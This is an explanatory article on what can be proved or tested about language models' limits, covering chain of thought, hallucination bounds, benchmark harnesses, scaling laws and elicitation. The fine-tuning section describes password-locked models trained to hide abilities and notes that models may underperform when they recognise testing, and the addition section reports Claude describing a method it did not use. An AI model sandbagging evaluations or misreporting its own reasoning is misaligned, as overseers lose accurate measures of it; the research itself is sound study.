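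A person given five cups in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them can follow the instructions one at a time and remember the current order. A model that has to answer at once must combine the whole list in a fixed number of rounds. This is harder than adding a list of numbers, which a network can do in parallel because the order doesn't matter. With cups, swapping the first and second and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

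*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises the earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Besides the usual AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1, which makes counting easy.

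The limit holds for every possible setting of the parameters, so it does not depend on how anyone trained the model or on what anyone knows about its procedure. It does depend on several assumptions:

- The number of layers is fixed, and each number inside the model has limited precision, which may grow only slowly with the input length.
- Tracking the cups is outside TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.
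- The result concerns what happens as inputs get longer and longer. It doesn't give a length at which a particular model will fail.

### How writing out the steps removes the limit

A model that writes intermediate steps before answering (a chain of thought) can use each token it has written as input for the next pass. For the cups, it could write down the current order after every instruction. Each pass would then have to apply only one rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, depending on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length n:

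| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ | Adding up a list of numbers |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more | They found no concrete reasoning problem where this helps |
| In proportion to n | Anything that requires only a fixed number of possible states to keep track of | Tracking the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of n (the class P) | Finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |

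The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token for each of the machine's steps. It assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. It shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many steps would probably be impractical.

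*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a version of the cups problem with 60 possible rearrangements, where guessing is right 1.67% of the time. Small transformers trained to write the running result after every instruction gave the right answer every time, for lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models that learned to answer without intermediate steps could track only a limited number of instructions: about 8 with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

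He and colleagues also gave the problem, written out in words, to open models in the Qwen3 family. When the models answered without reasoning, none scored above 3%, even with only four rearrangements. The researchers take this as support for the theory, but four rearrangements should not be too many for one pass, since the small two-layer networks managed about eight. The Qwen3 models did just as badly on two related tasks that a fixed number of layers can solve in principle. Their failures probably had more to do with training or the wording of the problem than with the proven limit.

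A proof that something is possible doesn't mean that a given model can do it either. Even with its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved only 62% of the problems with four rearrangements and 29% of those with eight, although a transformer can in theory solve them at any length. On the mathematics benchmarks in the same paper, removing the reasoning lowered the models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points, but nobody knows the theoretical ceiling for those benchmarks.

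The one-pass theorem therefore bounds any model of a given architecture that answers without intermediate steps, however it is trained. Filler tokens do not help, because their content does not carry a result from one pass to the next. Longer reasoning helps, as does a tool such as a code interpreter, which can carry out the steps itself.

Tokenization also makes it hard for a model to count letters, but it doesn't set a ceiling, because a model can spell the word out first. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters aren't separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counts one D.

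### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Another group of proofs concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala derive a minimum rate of hallucination from the pretraining objective, without assuming that the model is a transformer. Their result applies to calibrated models, meaning those whose probabilities for pieces of information match how often they occur in real text. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

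The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from a rule. Suppose a model learns from a large sample of such facts, and 20% of the sample consists of facts that appear only once. By an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the facts in the next batch of text will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it hasn't seen. Each unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the model has no basis for choosing among them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

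The number of facts that appear once is used only to estimate how much the model has not seen. The model may have memorised all of those facts and still get other people's birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

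If 20% of birthdays are seen once, there are 100 million examples and calibration is perfect, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the formula gives no useful minimum. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version of the earlier bound similarly becomes vacuous when the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

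Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, which gives a reason to assume it. Kalai and colleagues measure miscalibration at one probability threshold. If a model gave the answers above that threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. A model trained to a minimum of the loss should therefore have little miscalibration of this kind. The training objective does lead to a limit here, because the proof uses only the probabilities that the objective rewards and assumes nothing about how the model computes them.

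The limit is narrow, however. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training data, or about arithmetic, where it could learn the rule. Their proof also assumes that the training data has no errors and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The proof does not cover how well a model can reason. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text accurately.

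Researchers also can't easily use the formula to forecast a real model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the strength of the relationship varies considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Measuring miscalibration requires knowing the true distribution of facts, which is often impossible outside an experiment.

### What changes when the model can abstain

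A model can avoid these errors if it outputs "I don't know" more often than such responses appear in its training text. This makes it miscalibrated, so the last term in the formula grows and the minimum error rate can fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial example, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it has little use as a language model. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning pretrained models without later training.

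OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers and about a third as many wrong ones. Abstaining reduced its errors without supplying the missing knowledge, so a limit on errors is different from a limit on right answers. Longer reasoning cannot recover an arbitrary birthday that a model never learned, although it may make the model more likely to abstain. A search tool can find the date if someone has published it. If nobody has the information to answer a question, the model can only abstain or guess.

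Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Graded this way, o4-mini scores 24 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.5, each error loses one point. From the results in the table, gpt-5-thinking-mini would then score −4 and o4-mini −51, although neither model had been told about the penalty.

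Reports of this work often omit the condition about calibration. Heise's news article *OpenAI Paper* states that OpenAI considers hallucinations unavoidable, but the blog post lists that claim as a misconception. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate". That may be true of a general-purpose model that tries to answer everything, but the program with the database shows that not every system must hallucinate.

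Current models do not reliably express doubt when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers that expressed no doubt, 40.2% were wrong, so a user could not safely take the absence of doubt as a sign that the model knew the answer.

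## What do passed and failed tests show about a model's abilities?

Most claims about what a model cannot do rest on failed tests rather than proofs. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who experimented with GPT-3 soon after its release, warned in July 2020 that such failures are weak evidence of a limit. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes his reminder that sampling, or drawing replies from a model, can prove the presence of knowledge "but not the absence". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

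A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a model lacks a capability only if every way of asking fails. Branwen found that when GPT-3 seemed unable to do something, he could nearly always get it to succeed by changing the prompt and settings.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of ability if luck could explain it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. A correct answer to an open-ended question, with thousands of possible wrong answers, is much stronger evidence.

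### Nonsense questions

In Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), GPT-3 could name the US president in 1955, but it also answered nonsensical questions as if they made sense. Many people took this failure for a limit on the model's abilities. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a response to Lacker's test, lists examples, including GPT-3's answers that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

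Lacker began every session with a prompt of sample questions and answers, starting with one about life expectancy in the United States. GPT-3 had learned to continue text. If a document answers each question directly, the most likely continuation after a silly question is another direct answer, whether or not the model can tell the question is silly.

In 2022 a user called "rictic" on the website LessWrong tried a different prompt in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. Rictic instructed GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer questions about real events. Rictic claimed that GPT-3 could then often tell the two apart.

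The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) tested this with a modified prompt that also allowed "I don't know" and included three examples. GPT-3 correctly rejected a question about a prophet's pet lobster, but it also rejected, with "yo be real", the meaningful question of whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the seven questions it answered, it got five right. It correctly predicted a solar eclipse in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but also predicted one there on 7 April.

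Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance, although his sample was very small, and that it was "certainly not reliable". A different prompt had brought out some ability to detect nonsense, so Lacker's results did not show that GPT-3 lacked it. But the ability was patchy, and a few good answers to rictic's prompt would have made it look more reliable than it was.

### "Let's think step by step"

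Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer. On MultiArith, a collection of arithmetic word problems, this raised the score of an instruction-following version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder collection of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The wording mattered, since adding "Abrakadabra!" instead gave a score of 15.5% on MultiArith.

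The parameters were the same throughout, so the written steps probably made the difference. The 17.7% was therefore a fair measure of how well the model could answer immediately, but a poor one of how well it could do the same problems if it wrote out its working. Before 2022, few users would have known to ask it to do that.

### One model with two scores

The same difficulty affects tests of current models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The non-profit ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human player.

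In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. It shows the model each new screen, passes on the model's moves and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long, it compresses the record (compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

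| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores come from different rows, but the gap between the harnesses at maximum effort is nearly as large. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. The small differences within the right-hand column may be due to chance, because each ARC Prize result comes from a single run.

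OpenAI had described the cause in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

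OpenAI has an obvious interest in a method that makes its models look better, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra confirm that the harness affects scores. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter harness to show what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it, which is closer to how customers use it.

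Mixing results from the two harnesses leads to bad comparisons. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

A harness can also do part of the work. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the builders already knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score reflected human knowledge of that game. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different, because it adds no information about a game beyond what the model learned by playing. Astra's higher score is therefore the relevant one for judging whether it can solve these games, and someone who had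 seen only the 62.7% would have placed its limit much too low.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known recent attempt to find a limit through failed tests is a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Problems from mathematics competitions may appear in training data, so the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time.

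One was the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves:

| Disks | Moves |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |

In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

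The team tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples per model at each level of difficulty. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds fell to nearly zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the reasoning models approached that point, they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

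*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised several objections. The most damaging was that some of the puzzles had no solution. The boat in the harder River Crossing puzzles held three people, too few to get six or more pairs across. The grading program had marked models wrong for not solving these impossible puzzles.

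Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model would write. In one replication, a model stopped partway through, writing that the pattern continued and that it was stopping to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for firm statistics.

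Lawsen's point about length doesn't fully explain the failures. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and he acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine. He attributes this to models stopping on their own before they reach the limit. Shojaee and colleagues reply in their revised paper that the models were making illegal moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came at about move 40 of 255.

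Occasional slips could also look like a collapse because, as Lawsen notes, small error rates add up over a long answer. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time, even if it used the same method for both. This explanation doesn't fit the results very well, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 97%, then at a constant rate of slips it would still succeed 78% of the time with eight disks, yet the models began to collapse at about eight disks.

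Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random choices between tokens caused the errors. They reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most probable token, and its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier. With random sampling, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles.

### What survived the objections

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together in conversation, they started to struggle at four disks, often because they moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

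River Crossing turned out differently. When the team tested only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, which are long but easy. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways across.

Shojaee and colleagues had by then dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi ones. They maintained that their River Crossing findings still held, because the models they tested mostly failed even with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. But Gemini had little trouble with two-person boats. The result therefore held for the models Apple tested but not for reasoning models in general, even in the same year.

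The evidence still shows that several reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure by writing down every move, even when they had room to do so and knew the algorithm. This is a real weakness, and shorter answers did not remove it in Gemini's case. But it does not establish a barrier to reasoning. Models of the same generation could write a program that would make the moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that using tools would not show anything about a model's own reasoning, and that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data anyway. A memorised program would indeed be poor evidence of reasoning, but it would still be evidence of what the system can get done.

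### How much can repeated failure prove?

Repeated failures do allow a numerical conclusion. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of failing n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails 100 times out of 100, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is at most about 3%. That upper limit rises to 11% if the model fails all 25 samples that Apple took per level, and to 26% if it fails all 10 trials that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran for each puzzle.

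A success rate below 3% can still be useful. A model that answers correctly 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but someone who draws 500 answers and checks them with a program would find at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time. This is realistic for mathematics and code, which can often be checked automatically, but much less so for an essay or a medical diagnosis.

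The calculation also depends on the tries being independent. Developers usually let users set a "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so a hundred tries give no more information than one. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* notes that if the most probable answer is wrong, GPT-3 will return it every time at this setting, even when randomly sampling answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one.

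Above all, the limit of 3/n applies only to the way of asking that was tested. The model might have answered a thousand nonsense questions after Lacker's prompt as if they made sense, and the upper limit of 0.3% would have been correct for that prompt but would not have applied to rictic's. No formula covers all possible prompts, because the prompts people try are not a random sample of them.

### Why fine-tuning is a stronger test

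Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, avoids part of this problem. It adjusts the model's parameters directly through gradient descent, so nobody has to guess which words in a prompt will bring out an ability. If the model already contains most of the procedure, small changes should be enough to make the model use it for the task.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password would have concluded that the models lacked abilities that the researchers knew they had. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered these abilities in full, without the password. Training on some tasks also unlocked abilities in others.

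If a model still fails after a serious attempt at fine-tuning, that is much better evidence that it lacks an ability than any number of failed prompts. It is not conclusive, because the examples may be too few or the training settings poor. In reinforcement learning of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1, a model also learns nothing from a problem that it gets wrong on every attempt.

A success after fine-tuning is also harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new. The more examples the training needs, the less likely it is that the model already had the ability. This may not matter much for a forecast of what a model could do after further training, since a newly learned ability counts too.

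Failures also call for caution because a model may perform below its ability when it recognises that someone is testing it.

### When a model passes

A pass shows that the model can do the task as the tester presented it. How much a pass shows about the model's ability to do other tasks depends on how the model got its answers.

A model may pass a test because it has seen the problems before. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 papers, which suggests that these were no harder, but the models scored lower. One explanation is that the 2024 problems and their solutions were in the training data. ARC Prize keeps most of its games secret for this reason, but it has to send some of them to the companies whose models it tests and relies on their agreement not to keep the data.

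Even when a model has not memorised the answers, it may have used a method that works only on problems like those in the test. Addition is a good example, because language models are very good at short sums and several teams have studied their internal workings to find out why.

### Three accounts of how language models add

Children learn to add column by column, starting from the right and carrying a digit when a column comes to ten or more. This method works for numbers of any length. None of the teams that examined language models found this method in them.

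In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which are open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They found a small set of neurons that each apply a rough rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the score of answers between 150 and 180, while another raises the score of answers that end in 8. The right answer gets the highest score because it fits more of the rules than any other number. The team called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither memorise the sums nor follow a general algorithm.

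Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a tidier account, covering some of the same models, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent a number both along a line and on several circles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. The models then add the angles, much as the small modular-addition networks do in the Clock method. On the circle with ten steps to a turn, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

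Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, their diagram of how active features influence one another. The model worked along two main paths in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute the answer's last digit, 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

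When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of this. The model had learned to add through training and to explain addition from human-written texts, and nothing in training forced the two to agree. Testers therefore cannot find out a model's procedure just by asking for it.

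The three accounts may overlap. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 has an effect that repeats every ten numbers, as expected from a circle with ten steps. A rule such as "between 150 and 180" resembles the path that estimates the size of the answer. But the accounts differ on whether the models use one method with some noise or many separate tricks, and for two of the models this disagreement is about the same parameters.

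We can't predict from a model's perfect scores on two-digit sums how it would do with twenty digits, because different methods can produce those scores. A model that carries digits correctly should be able to add longer numbers if it has enough steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and a circle with 100 positions for representing numbers cannot by itself distinguish 95 from 195. A model that uses many separate heuristics will succeed wherever its rules cover the numbers.

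However, a set of rough rules can be useful well beyond the examples someone first tested. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 were also active in texts that were not about arithmetic, such as citations in which the year depends on a journal's age and volume number.

### Taxi routes and planets

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa, then at Harvard, show that a model can do very well on an ordinary test and much worse after a small change.

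In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and the turns in between. The trained models produced legal turns nearly 100% of the time and could find valid routes between points they had not seen paired before. This success does not by itself show that they had learned the street map.

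The team then reconstructed the map that each model's directions implied. The map from a model trained on the shortest routes contained streets that do not exist, some with physically impossible directions and some that would have to pass over others. When the team added a 1% chance at each turn that a model would be forced onto a different legal street, the share of successful journeys fell from almost 100% to about two thirds.

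A model trained on random journeys coped with detours much better than the one trained on shortest routes, perhaps because shortest routes contain no wrong turns from which a model could learn to recover. Both models chose legal turns almost perfectly, so the difference between them became clear only when they were tested on detours.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were extremely accurate. Isaac Newton explained such orbits with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance:

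force = G × mass₁ × mass₂ / distance²

If the model relied on something like this law, it should be easy to teach it to output the force on a planet. The researchers fine-tuned it on a few examples, but it predicted the forces poorly. They then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used different solar systems.

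The model's success at predicting orbits is less surprising than it may seem, because an accurate description of a planet's path is enough to predict its next position. Johannes Kepler produced such descriptions decades before Newton published his law of gravity. They do not include the forces, and they would not help with a gravity problem that has no orbits.

Like any failed test, the force test might have missed something that more examples or better fine-tuning would have uncovered. The results are consistent with the model having no version of Newton's law that it could readily apply, which is a weaker claim than saying that it had learned nothing general about gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also gave the force problem to large commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, with the examples in the prompt. These models also proposed wrong laws, although Newton's law must appear many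 times in their training data. Branwen's warning applies fully to this failure, because the researchers only prompted these models.

Othello-GPT, which was also trained on sequences, did represent the board and used that representation to choose its moves. A model can score well on its training task with or without such a representation.

### What a pass says about new cases

If a model solves 100 problems out of 100, its failure rate on problems from the same source is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. This is a solid basis for many practical decisions. A company that wants a model to sort invoices can test it on a random sample of its own invoices, without knowing how the model sorts them, as long as the kind of invoices it receives doesn't change.

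A failure rate estimated on problems from one source does not apply to problems from another. A model trained on taxi journeys could have passed thousands of tests on ordinary journeys, putting its estimated failure rate on them well under 1%, and still have failed on about a third of journeys with detours. More tests on ordinary journeys would not have revealed this.

Testers can learn more from problems on which the possible methods would give different answers. Sums with long chains of carries might show whether a model is carrying or using a bag of heuristics, which two-digit sums cannot show. Changing the names and numbers in a well-known mathematics problem helps testers tell recall from reasoning. Each such test that a model passes rules out some of the narrow methods, but only ones the testers have thought of.

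Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence of ability than most test scores. The games used for the official score are not public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions, and every game requires the player to discover new rules. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It would probably do well on other games of the same kind. ARC Prize warns against concluding much more than that, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

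## Can abilities be forecast from trends without knowing the mechanism?

Tests can only measure models that already exist, so researchers usually forecast the next model by plotting the results of earlier ones against size, computing power or date and extending the line. This requires no knowledge of how the models work. It predicts the loss very well, but is much less successful at predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do.

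### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

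N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, chosen so that the formula matches the measured losses as closely as possible. Each term has a meaning:

- **E** is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is never fully predictable, so some loss would remain even then.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
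- **B/D^β** is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the original paper and fitted the constants again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between size and data. Earlier work had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. They concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To check this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same budget as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. The corrected formula gives these losses for the two models:

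| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Ideal predictor (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Extra loss from size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Extra loss from data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Total | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. The formula predicts a difference of only 0.026 in the two models' losses, and nothing in it indicates that this would raise an exam score by seven points.

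Returns from scaling diminish quickly. Halving the extra loss from limited model size takes about 7.3 times as many parameters (N), and halving the extra loss from limited data takes about 6.7 times as much text (D). Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both takes about 49 times as much compute.

### Is E a ceiling?

The constant E limits only how low the loss can go. A predictor that reached it would have to use every regularity in the text, including those only an expert would notice, and the formula doesn't specify what such a predictor could do. E also depends on the text, since some kinds of text are more predictable than others.

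The value of the floor, E, is also uncertain. The original fit put E at 1.69 and Chinchilla's loss about 0.23 above it. The corrected fit, based on the same experiments, puts E at 1.82 and the gap at 0.16. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference mainly to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The faulty fit also implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 changed the data term by about 13%.

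For a model of fixed size, the formula does give a higher floor. With 7 billion parameters and unlimited text, the loss could never fall below 1.8172 + 0.1815, or about 2.00, which is no better than Gopher's. But that conclusion applies the formula far outside the range of the original experiments. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) notes that the formula predicts endless improvement as tokens per parameter increase, and tested ratios of up to 10,000. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best choice only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and developers often train a small model for longer because it is cheaper to run. Ratios well above 20 are now common. Olmo 3, for instance, had about 170 tokens per parameter.

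### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast of this kind. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the loss in terms of computing power, C:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The constant c plays the same role as E, and b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as C grows. Shortly after training began, OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, although the small models had used up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4.

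OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at least 1,000 times less computing power. For each problem, it estimated how often a model's attempts passed the tests, then averaged the logarithms of these rates:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose a small model solves each problem 5% of the time. Minus the natural logarithm of 0.05 is 3.0. If every tenfold increase in computing power multiplies this number by 0.6, it falls to 1.8, 1.08 and then 0.65, and the pass rate rises to 17%, 34% and 52%. We can thus forecast a large rise in ability from a simple trend on the logarithmic scale.

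This works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts for most groups were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

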